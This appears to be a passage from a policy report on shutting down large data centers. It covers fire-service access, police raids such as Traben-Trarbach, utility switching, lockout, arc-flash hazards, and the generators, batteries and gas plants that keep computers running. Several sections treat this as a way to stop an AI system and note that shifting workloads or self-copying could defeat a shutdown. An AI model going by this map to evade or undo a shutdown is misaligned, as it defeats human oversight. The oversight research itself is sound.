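Barowy and Dodson want the plan to cover the hydrants, the points where crews connect hoses to the sprinklers, the fire protection systems and the building systems. They also want operators to mark the main gate, put signs above both sides of every door, and label hazardous areas. Signs are cheap and work even if no employee is available, but they are the remedy that conflicts most directly with a policy of leaving the interior unmarked.

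In the US, the International Fire Code requires an approved means of emergency operation on any security gate across a fire access road. It also lets the fire code official require a key box, a small safe on the outside of the building that holds keys for the fire department. Operators have to supply new keys when they change the locks. At a data center, the box may also need to hold an access card, which the operator has to keep active.

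An escort can be faster than a key box because a guard or engineer with full access can open doors and knows the way. Barowy and Dodson suggest high-visibility vests for the site's contact person and green lights on security vehicles, so that an arriving crew can see whom to ask. An escort without breathing apparatus cannot lead a crew into smoke, so they also recommend bringing data center staff into the command post and giving the incident commander access to the building's cameras. An engineer watching the video can then direct a crew from outside. The video may also show whether a battery is in thermal runaway, the self-heating failure that can spread from cell to cell, before anyone decides to open the door.

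Barowy and Dodson call this arrangement unified command. The site's staff join the fire service in running the incident, help account for employees, and report which alarms and suppression systems have operated. Engineers in the command post can also tell the incident commander which feeds and generators are still running, and can send for the people qualified to switch them off.

Most of these remedies cost little compared with a data center, but they need upkeep. Staff leave, operators add buildings and replace locks, and a crew that toured the site three years ago may have moved to another station. Neal and colleagues found that medical emergencies were the most common reason for a visit and that false alarms were also frequent, so a local crew may go through the gate fairly often. These visits help somewhat, but they rarely take a crew near the switchgear.

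### Secrecy and what to share

Operators have reasonable grounds for keeping the details of their buildings private. A map that shows firefighters where the batteries are would also help a saboteur. The layout may reveal to competitors how a company designs its power and cooling, and tenants' contracts may forbid the landlord to disclose where their machines are. Once several fire stations have copies of a drawing, the operator cannot easily get them back.

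Barowy and Dodson accept that some of the information is proprietary but argue that the two sides can find a balance. Their county's fire service is working on this with the industry. It has written an emergency response manual for data centers and is helping large companies give their employees an interactive fire safety plan.

A fire crew needs to know the route in, the hazards on the way, the location of the shutoffs, the water supply and a telephone number that someone will answer at any hour. It can work without much of what an operator wants to hide, such as who rents the servers and what they are computing. The operator could give the fire station only a summary and keep the detailed drawings at the guardhouse for the incident commander to use on arrival. A department can also limit who may open the plan, and many public-records laws, including Virginia's, allow officials to withhold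 certain security information.

Keeping everything at the guardhouse is risky because the guards may have to evacuate. It would also leave the authorities with very little if the operator refused to cooperate, so a government that wanted to be able to shut down a data center against its owner's wishes would need to hold the plan itself. Operators might well share less with the fire service if they thought the police would use the same plan against them, which would make ordinary fires more dangerous. The law could require disclosure, but a reluctant company could comply and still provide poor drawings.

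### Entry without cooperation: Traben-Trarbach

If the operator refuses to cooperate, police have to do without the escort, the working access card and the engineer in the command post. They have to bring enough people to control the site and its staff, and specialists who can deal with the equipment. Police have entered several data centers in criminal investigations without the consent of the people running the servers, but none of the operations described here had the stated aim of cutting power to a building.

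On the evening of September 26, 2019, German police stormed a data center in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach, a small town on the Moselle River. Its operators sold "bulletproof hosting", renting servers mostly to criminals and promising to keep them online whatever the authorities did. According to BGH (2023), the judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice in the case, the property covered 13 hectares (32 acres), and the bunker had more than 300 rooms on five underground floors. The group had moved there from a bunker in the Netherlands after a fire, during which firefighters discovered an ecstasy laboratory.

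The investigation began in 2014. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019), an article that criticizes the German government for selling the bunker with its computer cabling in place, reports almost five years of analyzing digital information and five months of planning the assault. *Amt, aber anders*, a brochure by the state police (Landeskriminalamt Rheinland-Pfalz) about their work, confirms that the investigation took several years and crossed borders. It doesn't say how long the police spent planning the entry, so the five-month figure comes from a single source.

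The police said more than 600 people took part in the operation, while the article gives the number as 650. DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019) reported that they included GSG 9, the German federal police's elite tactical unit. Johannes Kunz, the head of the state's criminal police, considered getting officers into the complex a success in itself. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that it was "secured at the highest military level" and that his officers had also overcome its digital protections.

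None of these accounts gives the time from the first officer's entry to control of the site. It was probably less than a day, because the operation began on a Thursday evening and the authorities announced on Friday that they had shut the data center down. None of the suspects was in the bunker at the time, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Police raid NATO bunker data center used illegal activities*, and police made the arrests at a local restaurant and in a town near Frankfurt. The case therefore does not show how long control would take if the operator's staff were inside and resisting.

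Press reports after the raid put the number of servers at about 200, but the state police later reported several hundred, with two million gigabytes of data. The police stayed for months, and technical experts spent three months on site making forensic copies, exact duplicates that investigators can search without altering the original. The courts used the results to convict eight people. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that all of the data center's equipment had been used for the crime, and ordered a new hearing on the items that the trial court had refused to confiscate.

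The copies were less useful against the customers. *Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) relays an Austrian newspaper's report that prosecutors had opened 227 follow-up cases and dropped most of them because they had no leads on who the customers were.

An emergency shutdown would not need five years of preparation, because most of that time went into learning what the servers were doing and proving that the operators knew. The five months of planning are more relevant. If the article is right, the police needed that long even though the German state had owned the bunker until 2013 and presumably still had drawings of it. Part of the time may have gone into arranging the arrests and the parallel raids in other countries. A government in a real emergency would accept more risk and move sooner, but it would also know less about the building.

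The number of officers needed can't be estimated from a site's area alone. A 300-acre campus like those planned near Dallas has about nine times the area of the German site, but it would not necessarily take nine times as many officers, or 5,400. Commercial operators are unlikely to resist police physically, and few of them work from a bunker. But a campus has many buildings, and officers would have to secure each one in which computers could keep running.

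### Seizures in the Netherlands

Dutch police took a much narrower approach on November 12, 2025, against another company they accused of bulletproof hosting. They seized about 250 physical servers from data centers in The Hague and Zoetermeer, according to PrivacyWeb's *Duizenden servers in beslaggenomen in omvangrijk cybercrime onderzoek*, which reproduces the police announcement. Each machine can run many virtual servers (software that behaves like a separate computer), so the seizure also took thousands of virtual servers offline.

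Neither the announcement nor the justice minister's later letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), gives the number of officers or the hours they spent on site. The minister wrote that the company had come up in more than 80 cybercrime investigations since 2022, and that such investigations can take months or years, although most cases call for immediate intervention to limit the harm.

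Removing the servers has some advantages over cutting the power. Other customers in the building can stay online because police do not need to switch off the site, and backup generators cannot restart servers that police have taken away. Police do need access to specific racks and someone who can identify them.

The method also works for more than 250 machines. In May 2026, Dutch investigators searched several locations and data centers and seized more than 800 servers in a sanctions case. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) links the case to Stark Industries, a hosting provider that became a major source of cyberattacks. But a 500 MW AI campus may contain hundreds of thousands of processors, too many for officers to carry out in an emergency. The authorities would have to stop the machines in place, through software or by cutting the power.

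### Preserving evidence and cutting power

Police who enter a data center usually want evidence, and a sudden loss of power can destroy some of it. A server loses everything in its working memory when the power goes, which may include the keys to encrypted disks. Investigators therefore often prefer to copy a running machine's memory before anyone turns it off. The three months of copying at Traben-Trarbach also required electricity, at least for the investigators' own equipment.

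The operator may instead want to obstruct the authorities. The founder of the Traben-Trarbach group had once destroyed a server's hard drive after an official inquiry about a drug market on it, so police had good reason to arrive without warning. A surprise raid takes planning, and police can't phone ahead to ask an engineer to open the gate. If the authorities only want to stop the computers, phoning the operator may be the fastest method. They lose little by trying it unless the operator would use the warning to move the work elsewhere.

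Dutch police have sometimes pursued both aims at once. After the November 2025 seizure, they said their first focus was to stop the crimes and that they would investigate the servers afterward. The following June, NCSC (2026), the Dutch cybersecurity center, announced a case in which investigators had traced a botnet, a network of at least 17 million hijacked devices, to 200 servers in the Netherlands. Police seized several of the servers as evidence, and the hosting company took the botnet offline.

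In an AI emergency, the authorities would probably also want to preserve evidence, since records of what the system had done could show whether it had copied itself to other sites. Cutting the power would normally leave files on disk intact, including saved checkpoints, but erase the contents of memory. Waiting for specialists to copy the memory would leave the system running, so whoever ordered the shutdown would have to decide whether to wait before the crews went in.

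## Cutting the utility supply at substations and switchgear

A utility can often cut the grid supply to a data center without sending anyone onto the site. The switching takes a fraction of a second, but finding the right feed and making sure it stays disconnected take much longer.

At most sites this alone does not bring the computers to load off, because backup power takes over.

### Breakers, disconnects and relays

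A circuit breaker is a switch that can stop a very large current. A data center building that draws 30 MW at 13,800 volts takes about 1,250 amperes through each of its three supply conductors, at least 60 times the limit of an ordinary household circuit. In a short circuit, the current can reach tens of thousands of amperes.

When two contacts separate under that kind of load, the last points of contact heat up and vaporize, and the gap fills with gas hot enough to conduct electricity. Current keeps flowing through this glowing channel, called an arc, even though the switch is mechanically open.

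A breaker has to put out the arc that forms when its contacts open. Alternating current falls to zero twice in every cycle, or 120 times a second on a 60-hertz grid, and the arc dies briefly each time. The contacts sit in a vacuum, an insulating gas or a blast of air, which clears the hot particles from the gap before the voltage rises again. The gap then no longer conducts, so the arc cannot restart.

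A disconnect switch (also called a disconnector or isolator) is much simpler. Its contacts usually separate in open air, and it has nothing to extinguish an arc. Opening one under full load could let the arc stretch to a neighboring conductor and cause a short circuit, wrecking the switch and perhaps killing the operator. Some similar-looking switches can interrupt a normal load current but not a short circuit. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, therefore requires utilities to ensure that any device their employees use to open a circuit under load is designed to interrupt the current involved.

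Once a breaker has stopped the current, an open disconnect gives workers a visible break between them and the source. They can't see whether the breaker's own contacts have parted, because those are hidden, and the indicator on the front could be wrong.

A protective relay measures current and voltage, compares them with settings that an engineer has chosen, and sends a breaker a signal to open if the readings indicate a fault. In a deliberate shutdown, a person gives the command instead, and the breaker opens in the same way. Relays and other automatic controls can also close a breaker again after a brief fault or move a site's load from one feed to another, so anyone who wants the power to stay off has to account for these functions.

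### How fast a breaker opens

Manufacturers state a breaker's speed in cycles of the alternating current. A typical rating is five cycles, measured from the trip signal to the end of the arc. Five cycles take about 83 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid and 100 milliseconds on Europe's 50-hertz grid. Some breakers are rated at only two or three cycles.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, relies on this speed to prevent wildfires. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* describes sensitive protection settings for lines in areas of high fire risk. With these settings, the power shuts off within a tenth of a second if a branch touches a line.

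People take far longer than the breaker to cut the supply. At the Strasbourg fire, the breaker would account for roughly a tenth of a second of the 58 minutes between the fire service's first alert to the utility and the supply going off, according to BEA-RI's recorded times.

### Three places to cut the supply

The utility can open a breaker from its control room or send a crew to open it at the upstream substation. The third option is to open the customer's own switchgear, on the other side of the ownership boundary.

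| | Utility control room | Upstream substation | Customer's switchgear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The utility's system operator | A utility crew, under the system operator's direction | The site's electrical staff or their contractor |
| Entry to the data center | Not needed | Not usually needed | Needed |
| What else loses power | Everything on the feed, which may include neighbors | Everything on the feed, which may include neighbors | Sometimes only one building, or part of one |
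| What can prevent it | A breaker without remote control, a communications fault, or a breaker that does not respond | A long drive, or crews busy elsewhere | Fire or smoke near the equipment, no qualified person, or a refusal |

The system operator is the person in the control room who directs switching on the utility's network. If a breaker can be controlled remotely, the operator can see on a screen whether it is open and how much current it carries, and can send the command to open it.

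Most of the delay comes before that command. The operator has to confirm that the caller is genuine and authorized to ask, and work out which breakers feed the site. A fire officer is likely to give a street address, but the utility identifies its equipment by circuit names and numbers. A pre-incident plan that lists the feeds under the utility's names would save time at almost no cost.

Disconnecting a very large site removes several hundred megawatts of load at once, which tends to raise the voltage and frequency on the surrounding grid, so the utility would normally want to warn the regional grid operator first. If there is time, it might also ask the site to reduce its computing before the breaker opens. But the grid in Virginia withstood a much larger sudden loss of load in July 2026, so in an emergency the risk from disconnecting one campus probably wouldn't justify a long delay.

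Whether other customers lose power depends on how the utility built the connection. A big campus often has its own substation, so opening its feeds affects nobody else. A smaller data center on an industrial estate may share a feed with its neighbors. The utility would then look for a breaker closer to the site or accept that a factory or a clinic will lose power too.

An upstream cut also removes grid power from everything on the site, including equipment that firefighters may want, such as the electric pump that supplies water to the sprinklers and hose connections in some buildings. Codes generally require a reliable supply or a backup for these pumps, but before the utility opens the feed, an incident commander would want to know what will keep the pump running.

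A crew has to go to the substation if the remote command is unavailable or fails. It also has to go if the power must stay off for long, because somebody has to lock the equipment. The substation may be miles from the data center or right next to it. At some campuses it is inside the outer fence, so the crew may have to pass through the site's gate.

The customer's switchgear offers the most control over what loses power. An engineer who knows the site can often cut the supply to one building while keeping power to the other buildings, the lighting and the fire pump. That suits a small fire in one room if the engineer can reach the switchgear safely, but it may be close to the fire. At Strasbourg, the utility's crew could not get permission to cut the power at the customer's switchgear because of the danger from the fire, so the utility opened the feed remotely.

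If the operator refused to cooperate with a lawful order, the authorities could still have the utility cut the grid supply from its control room, without anyone having to get past a guard.

### Confirming every feed

A site with two utility feeds commonly has controls that move the load from one to the other. If the utility opens the breaker on feed A, the switchgear connects the load to feed B, usually within seconds, so the site still has grid power. Batteries carry the load during the switch.

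If the control room shows zero current on feed A, the feed may still be live. Current drops to zero when the breaker opens, but also when the site moves its load to feed B or its generators. Someone has to test for voltage to find out whether the feed is dead.

If any one of three feeds can supply the whole site, grid power remains available until all three are open. The system operator therefore needs a separate confirmation for each feed, with the name of the breaker and the time it opened.

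The feeds may come from different substations, since a second feed offers little protection if it depends on the same equipment as the first. If the substations belong to different companies, two control rooms could be involved. Buildings on a campus may also be linked at medium voltage so that one can supply its neighbor during maintenance. A building whose own feed is open could then receive power from the neighboring building.

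A crew can open only the feeds it knows about. Drawings go out of date when an operator adds a building or a feed, which is one reason crews must test for voltage before they treat equipment as electrically safe.

### From the switching order to the grounds

One person can open a breaker, but making a circuit electrically safe takes several people, who divide the responsibility so that nobody can restore power while someone else is touching the conductors.

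Utilities usually begin with a written switching order that lists the devices to operate by their equipment labels. A second person often checks the order before anyone acts. Written orders are particularly important on a campus where the buildings share a layout, because a worker who enters the wrong building may find switchgear that looks the same.

When the system operator gives an instruction by phone or radio, the worker in the field repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct before the worker acts. NERC's communication standard for the high-voltage grid requires this for most spoken instructions between two people during an emergency. The exchange adds a few seconds and catches misheard numbers.

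OSHA assigns the remaining duties in its rule on electric power generation, transmission and distribution. One crew member takes charge of the "clearance", the system operator's permission to work on a particular section, and asks the operator to de-energize that section. The crew and the operator then isolate it by opening every connection to a known source. They make each opened device inoperable if the design allows, and attach tags that forbid anyone to operate it. Switches that could close automatically or by remote control also need a tag at the point of control, and the utility must disable the automatic or remote function where it can.

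Lockout means securing a switch, usually with a padlock, so that nobody can move it back. *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a guide from the safety publisher J. J. Keller, quotes OSHA's general rule on hazardous energy, which requires an isolating device to be one that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". Like an emergency power-off button, a command from a control room does not meet this test. It opens the breaker, but another command could close it again unless someone isolates and secures the breaker.

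After the system operator gives clearance, the crew tests for voltage with a detector. It then installs protective grounds, which are heavy cables that connect the conductors to the earth. If someone re-energized the line by mistake, the grounds would create a short circuit and the relays would trip the breaker. The grounds also carry away voltage that nearby live lines induce in a disconnected one. In high-voltage test laboratories, OSHA requires visible grounds before anyone starts work.

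Only after all this does the rule allow workers to consider the equipment de-energized, in the sense of electrically safe.

The rule makes an exception for simple jobs. A single crew can skip the tags and the request to the system operator if it can see the disconnecting device and nobody else can control it. That might cover a lineman working below an open switch on a pole. It would rarely apply to work at a data center with several feeds, where the crew cannot see all the switches at once and other people can operate some of them.

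Restoring the power also depends on the person in charge. Before giving up the clearance, that person must warn every worker under it, make sure they are all clear of the equipment, and see that the crew has removed its grounds. Several crews can share one person in charge, or each can follow the whole procedure separately and coordinate with the others. A clearance can pass from one shift to the next as long as the system operator and the crew know who now holds it.

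This system suits a fire well because it gives the incident commander a named person who can say which circuits are safe, and the utility is not supposed to restore the supply until that person agrees. Not every firefighter needs to understand the switching, but they all need to know which equipment the clearance covers, because switchgear two rooms away may still be live.

The tagging system is less suited to an order to keep an AI system switched off. The tags mean that employees are at work, but there may be nobody working on the equipment. The utility would probably need a different kind of hold, with a clear rule about who can lift it. At the customer's switchgear, the site's own staff might also have keys and tools. OSHA's rule requires an employer to disable any open disconnecting device that people outside its control can reach, but only when the device is open to protect employees,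 so a government would have to write its own instruction for a shutdown that protects the public.

### Arc flash

An arc flash is an explosive release of heat and light when current jumps through the air between conductors. A dropped tool, damaged insulation or a failing switch can start one. Someone nearby can suffer fatal burns without touching anything. The blast can also throw molten metal and pieces of the enclosure across the room.

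Engineers measure the danger of an arc flash as incident energy, the heat that reaches each square centimeter of a surface at the distance where a worker would stand. About 1.2 calories per square centimeter is enough to cause a second-degree burn on bare skin.

At a steady current, an arc that lasts twice as long delivers about twice the heat. If a worker would receive 3 calories per square centimeter during the 83 milliseconds a five-cycle breaker takes to open, an arc lasting a full second would deliver about 36. Fast relays and breakers therefore protect people as well as equipment. If the nearest breaker fails, one further upstream has to stop the current, normally after a deliberate delay, and the worker receives much more heat.

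In the United States, OSHA's rule covers the hazard in utility work. NFPA 70E, a standard on electrical safety at work, covers it in most other workplaces, including a data center's own electrical rooms. Engineers commonly calculate the energy with the IEEE 1584 method, which covers three-phase equipment up to 15,000 volts. In Britain, the Electricity at Work Regulations impose a general duty to prevent danger and also restrict work on or near live conductors.

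OSHA requires utilities to estimate the heat from an electric arc that each exposed worker could face. If the estimate exceeds 2 calories per square centimeter, the worker must wear protective clothing rated for at least that amount over the whole body, with limited exceptions for the hands, feet and head. Workers exposed to an arc must not wear clothing that could melt onto the skin, such as nylon or polyester that hasn't been suitably treated.

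Police and firefighters are not equipped to open medium-voltage switchgear, even if someone explains which handle to turn. Many police uniforms contain polyester, which can melt in an arc flash. A firefighter's coat resists flames, but manufacturers do not normally sell it as arc-rated clothing, and firefighting gloves are not made to insulate against high voltage.

People can also receive a shock without touching a conductor. For trained workers near exposed parts at 5,100 to 15,000 volts, OSHA gives a minimum distance of 65 centimeters from a single conductor. The electricity accounts for only 4 centimeters of this, and nearly all the rest is a margin for unplanned movements, such as slipping or reaching for a falling tool. At the 500,000-volt level, where some of the largest sites connect to the grid, the minimum distance is about 5 meters.

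The same rule requires workers to treat the metal housing of a breaker or transformer as live unless the employer has checked that it is grounded. A fire may have damaged the ground connection since the last inspection. Soot and water can also create paths for current across insulation that was sound before the fire. BEA-RI reports that firefighters at the Strasbourg site could see electric arcs in the power room when they arrived.

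For these reasons, firefighters and police normally leave medium-voltage equipment to qualified staff. General electrical training is not enough to qualify someone, who must also be able to recognize live parts, determine their voltage, keep the right distance and use the protective equipment for that particular work. The incident commander can decide to cut the power and keep people back until it is off, but a qualified person has to operate the switchgear. Remote switching is safer because nobody has to stand in front of the breaker when it opens.

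### How soon a utility crew arrives

California's utility regulator requires the large electric companies to report how long they take to reach an emergency, measured from when the utility receives the call to when a qualified person arrives. These calls include those from fire departments and police and those to the company's own safety line.

PG&E's *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2026) gives an average response time of 29 minutes and a median of 27 for 2025, compared with 31 and 29 ten years earlier. Staff enter each call in a database while still on the phone with the emergency agency, which prevents late entries from making response times look shorter. Responders press an "onsite" button when they arrive, and the company can check doubtful times against the vehicle's GPS data.

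The better-known 60-minute measure is an industry benchmark for the percentage of calls from emergency agencies that a utility reaches within an hour. California's formal metric uses the average and median response times instead. PG&E includes the 60-minute measure in the performance goals of more than a dozen senior managers.

PG&E is faster than most utilities. Its target for 2026 is an average below 44 minutes, which it derived from industry data in 2021. PG&E estimates that 44 minutes is the cutoff for the fastest quarter of utilities, and if that is right, about three-quarters of those compared took longer on average. A planner without local figures would do better to assume 45 minutes to an hour than to use PG&E's 29 minutes.

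Under the Ontario Energy Board's *RRR Filing Guide for Electricity Distributors* (2026), a local utility must respond to calls from the fire, ambulance or police services within 60 minutes in urban areas and 120 minutes in rural ones at least 80 percent of the time. The rural limit may be more relevant to new AI campuses, many of which are on cheap land outside cities.

The only European case fits this range. In Strasbourg, the on-call crew reached the data center at about 1:30 a.m., 35 minutes after the fire service alerted the utility.

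Nights and storms can both slow a response. Until recently PG&E phoned its off-duty responders one after another, in a fixed order. Its plan for 2026 was to contact them all at once when a public agency called after hours. In San Diego, a storm on December 24, 2025, produced 70 emergency orders, more than twice as many as on any other day that year. SDG&E, the local utility, reports that weather had the greatest effect on its response times in 2025. If a data center caught fire during such a storm, the utility would have to handle the call alongside dozens of fallen power lines, although a dispatcher would presumably give it higher priority.

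These figures cover only the time to arrive, not the time to get through the gate, agree on a switching order and open a breaker or switch. Many of the calls concern fallen wires, and the first person to arrive may be there mainly to assess the danger and keep people away. PG&E says it also trains "non-traditional" staff for standby duty, and some of them may not be qualified to switch at a large substation. A second, more specialized crew might then have to drive out too.

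If the feeds can be switched remotely and control room staff know which ones supply the data center, the system operator can open them before the first crew arrives. The crew can then isolate and lock them on site.

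## Stopping generators, on-site power plants and battery backup

After the utility opens the last feed, the computers run on equipment that belongs to the customer or a company it has hired. They lose power only when qualified people stop that equipment or disconnect it from them, or when it runs out of energy. Most batteries run out in minutes and most diesel generators in days, but a gas plant supplied by a pipeline may never run out.

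### When the grid supply is lost

When utility power fails, the UPS carries the load first. Control equipment monitors the incoming voltage and signals the generators to start if it does not return within a set time. *Diesel Generators*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives a typical starting time of 10 to 20 seconds from cold. It also cites a US standard, NFPA 110, that requires emergency generators to start within 10 seconds and reach full load within 60. Generators that share a load must match one another's voltage and frequency before they connect. The control equipment then switches the load from the dead utility feed to the generators, and the batteries begin to recharge.

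At an ordinary site, the batteries are the only source of power for about a minute. If someone stops the generators the next day, the batteries will probably have recharged and will carry the load again.

Some sites stay on their generators even when the grid is working normally. NERC's *Incident Review* examines a fault in July 2024 after which data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore a damaged line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centers had controls that count such dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, transfer the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. A fire crew could therefore find a site already running on diesel while its utility feeds are live but carry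 no current.

Disconnecting one site can also affect its neighbors. According to PJM, the loss of the first wave of data centers in the July 2026 event in Virginia raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second wave to switch to backup power. The first wave totaled nearly 3,000 MW, so disconnecting a single 500 MW campus would cause a much smaller disturbance.

### Diesel generators

Most data center operators use diesel generators for backup, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Stopping one generator may not cut the power, because at a redundant site the UPS supplies power for a few seconds while an idle generator starts. Neal and colleagues warn that such a start can endanger firefighters and patients near the machine. Cutting power to the load requires stopping every running generator and preventing the idle ones from starting.

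Only the site's power engineers and technicians from the manufacturer or a service contractor are qualified to shut down this equipment. US rules generally require a manual stop control outside the generator's room, so a firefighter could stop a single machine in an emergency. But the firefighter would not know what would start in its place, and the control does not lock the machine off.

An engineer can often stop a group of generators from one place. According to the textbook chapter, a master controller shares the load among the machines in a group, and operators can also control them remotely. However, a large site may have several groups. At a site with separate "A" and "B" sources, designers avoid a shared control whose failure could stop both, so the engineer may have to give the command more than once. On a campus, each building may need its own command.

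Responders can't count on the generators failing to start. According to *Diesel Generators*, about 1 percent of well-maintained generators fail, and more than 5 percent of poorly maintained ones. On a campus with 200 generators, about two would fail, or perhaps ten with poor maintenance, and spares would normally replace them.

Responders had generators turned off at a data center fire in the United Arab Emirates. A stopped generator still has a charged starting battery and live control circuits. Its output cables may also be live, because other generators feed the same switchgear. Until a qualified person has disabled and locked the generator, an automatic signal or an employee at a control center in another city could restart it. A restart could endanger crews near the machine, and an unwilling operator could use it to undo a shutdown ordered by a government.

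### Gas turbines and fuel cells

Gas turbines and gas piston engines burn gas to spin a generator, while fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. Data centers can use any of these as backup, but diesel engines start faster. Mission Critical Magazine's *CapEx vs OpEx* gives 10 to 30 seconds as the typical start-time requirement, and ranks engines above turbines and diesel above gas for starting. On-site gas equipment therefore often runs continuously as the main supply.

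The operators of an on-site power plant are the people to stop it, and they may not work for the data center. Thomas (2026), writing for the energy research firm Cleanview, reports that at one AI campus in Texas, VoltaGrid holds the permit for the gas plant, Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, and OpenAI will use it. An order addressed only to the AI company might not bind the company that can shut down the plant.

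Power plants usually have a control room where a few people can shut down every unit, so a single large plant may be easier to stop than hundreds of separate diesels. The plant's operators would want to coordinate with the data center first. If the computers stop suddenly on a site with no grid connection, the surplus power has nowhere to go, so the plant must reduce its output almost immediately. Protective equipment should handle this, but a planned reduction puts less stress on the machines and is less likely to go wrong.

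Unless someone shuts it down, an on-site gas plant can run for as long as gas arrives and the machines need no major repair. The gas supplier may be able to cut off the fuel from outside the site, as an electric utility can disconnect a feed upstream. The supplier would need its own legal authority to do so, and some plants keep a second fuel they could switch to.

A turbine stays hot for hours after it stops, and pumps keep circulating oil while it cools. The plant's auxiliary circuits therefore remain live, often with their own batteries. High-temperature fuel cells also cool slowly and can hold a voltage until the remaining fuel is gone. During this time the plant is not electrically safe, even if the site has reached load off.

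### UPS batteries

The number of UPS units depends on the design. A central unit typically handles 2 to 5 MW, according to NERC, and a rack-mounted unit handles 3 to 4 kW. Leaving out spares, a 20 MW load would need four to ten central units or 5,000 to about 6,700 rack-mounted ones. Two engineers could visit ten central units fairly quickly. Visiting 5,000 racks in an emergency would be impractical, so the operator would have to switch the units off through software, cut the circuits between the units and the servers where the design allows, or let the batteries run down.

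The time that takes follows from a simple calculation. Energy equals power multiplied by time, so a 20 MW load with five minutes of backup needs a battery that can deliver:

20 MW × 5/60 hours = about 1.67 megawatt-hours (MWh)

If the load falls to a tenth, the same charge lasts ten times as long:

1.67 MWh ÷ 2 MW = about 0.83 hours, or 50 minutes

ABB, which makes electrical equipment, says UPS batteries last from two or three minutes up to seven to ten minutes. At a tenth of the load, that would become roughly 20 to 100 minutes. This estimate ignores losses in the UPS, which take a larger share of the energy at low load. Old batteries also hold less than their rated charge, while lead-acid batteries deliver somewhat more energy when they discharge slowly.

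The load is rarely the same in every room. A UPS that feeds a half-empty room may run twice as long as an identical unit that feeds a full one, so parts of the site can stay on after most of it has lost power. If the operator shuts down nearly all the servers but leaves a few running, those few could have power for an hour. An incident commander at a fire, or an official who needs to know that an AI system has stopped, has to allow for the room whose batteries last longest.

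Some sites use a rotary UPS, which stores energy in a spinning flywheel instead of a battery. A clutch connects the flywheel to a diesel engine, which starts when the grid voltage drops. The flywheel runs down quickly, but the engine can run as long as it has fuel, so responders have to treat the unit as a generator. Staff typically have to return its load to the grid by hand.

The site's engineers or the manufacturer's technicians can turn off a UPS. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button that can do the same for that room, but Neal and colleagues advise firefighters to consider it only when there is an immediate threat to life. A building manager told them that pressing it could cost millions of dollars. In other emergencies, the operator can often move the room's work to other servers before cutting the power. This is useful in a fire, but it could defeat the purpose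 of an order to stop an AI system, so such an order would have to forbid it.

Turning off the UPS output and letting the battery run down both cut power to the servers, but they leave different amounts of charge in the batteries. Air Coalition's *Supplemental and Incidental Energy Fire Hazards*, a summary for fire officers, describes UPS rooms as full of large batteries charged to capacity. If an engineer turns off the output in the first minute, nearly all of that charge stays in the cells as stranded energy. If the battery powers the servers until it cuts out, much less remains, although the terminals can still give a dangerous shock. A crew that has to work near the batteries may prefer to let them run down, while officials trying to interrupt a cyberattack would want the output off at once.

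### Large battery installations

A few data centers have much larger batteries, usually in outdoor containers. A commentary in *News From The States* urging Virginia to replace diesel backup gives four hours as the typical duration of a lithium-ion installation, and says very few operators use one as their first source of backup. For a 20 MW load, a four-hour battery stores 80 MWh, 48 times as much as the five-minute UPS. At a tenth of that load, the battery would last 40 hours.

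Other large batteries work alongside a gas plant. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) describes a planned plant for AI computing with a battery that balances the load by absorbing or supplying power as demand changes. Its charge would vary during the day, so responders could not assume that it was full or that it would last four hours. The battery may also be able to supply the power that a stopped gas plant needs to restart, so an order for a long shutdown would have to cover both the battery and the plant.

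The battery's operator or manufacturer can usually stop the whole installation from supplying power through one control system, sometimes from a remote center. This can be quick, but the direct-current equipment inside every container stays live, and qualified technicians have to isolate and test the installation before anyone can work on it.

### Stopping the generators or waiting for the fuel to run out

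Published figures for the diesel stored at data centers range from half a day to four days:

- 12 hours at a Tier II data center, a design with some redundant equipment, in Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*
- up to 48 hours at Microsoft's sites, according to Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022)
- 24 to 72 hours, according to ABB
- 72 hours or more at many commercial data centers, according to *Diesel Generators*
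- up to 96 hours, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*

Redundant generators can extend these times. Microsoft keeps a separate tank for each generator. If a site with this arrangement has eight generators, each with 48 hours of fuel, but needs only three at a time, using them in turn makes the fuel last 8 ÷ 3 × 48 = 128 hours, or more than five days. The generators would stop one after another, and the computers would keep running until fewer than three generators had fuel.

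Fuel deliveries would keep the generators running longer. At the rates of fuel use in *Diesel Generators*, generators supplying 20 MW burn 5,000 to 6,000 liters an hour, so a 30,000-liter tanker load would add five or six hours. ABB notes that some operators have contracts for priority delivery. Police who controlled the gate could turn tankers away if they had the legal authority, but the fuel already stored on site could still last for days.

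An engineer with access to the controls can normally stop a diesel generator within minutes, even if it first runs without load to cool down. Even at a site with many generators, this is far quicker than waiting for the fuel to run out. Waiting would make sense only if nobody could reach the controls safely, or if the operator refused to stop the generators and the authorities had no one else who could.

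Waiting is a much better choice with UPS batteries, because they last only minutes at full load and opening battery equipment in a hurry can kill someone. At a site with an ordinary UPS, responders will often do best to cut the utility supply, have the generators stopped and let the batteries run down. But they have to confirm that the batteries are supplying a load, because the batteries may stay almost full if the operator has already shut down the servers.

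### A campus with its own gas plant

Texas issued an air permit in January 2026 for a gas plant at GW Ranch, a planned AI campus in the west of the state. Amazon has confirmed buying the site, according to *Scoop*, an earlier Cleanview article (Thomas, 2026). The plant could generate up to 7.65 GW, about 15 times the demand of a 500 MW campus. It would not be connected to the Texas grid, at least at first.

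The plant does not exist yet, and the plans may change. If the campus opens as described, the electric utility could not shut it down, because there would be no utility feed to disconnect. The Texas arrangements for disconnecting large customers during a shortage would have no effect on it either. The authorities would have to deal with the plant's operator, the gas supplier or the engineers who control the switchgear between the plant and the computers.

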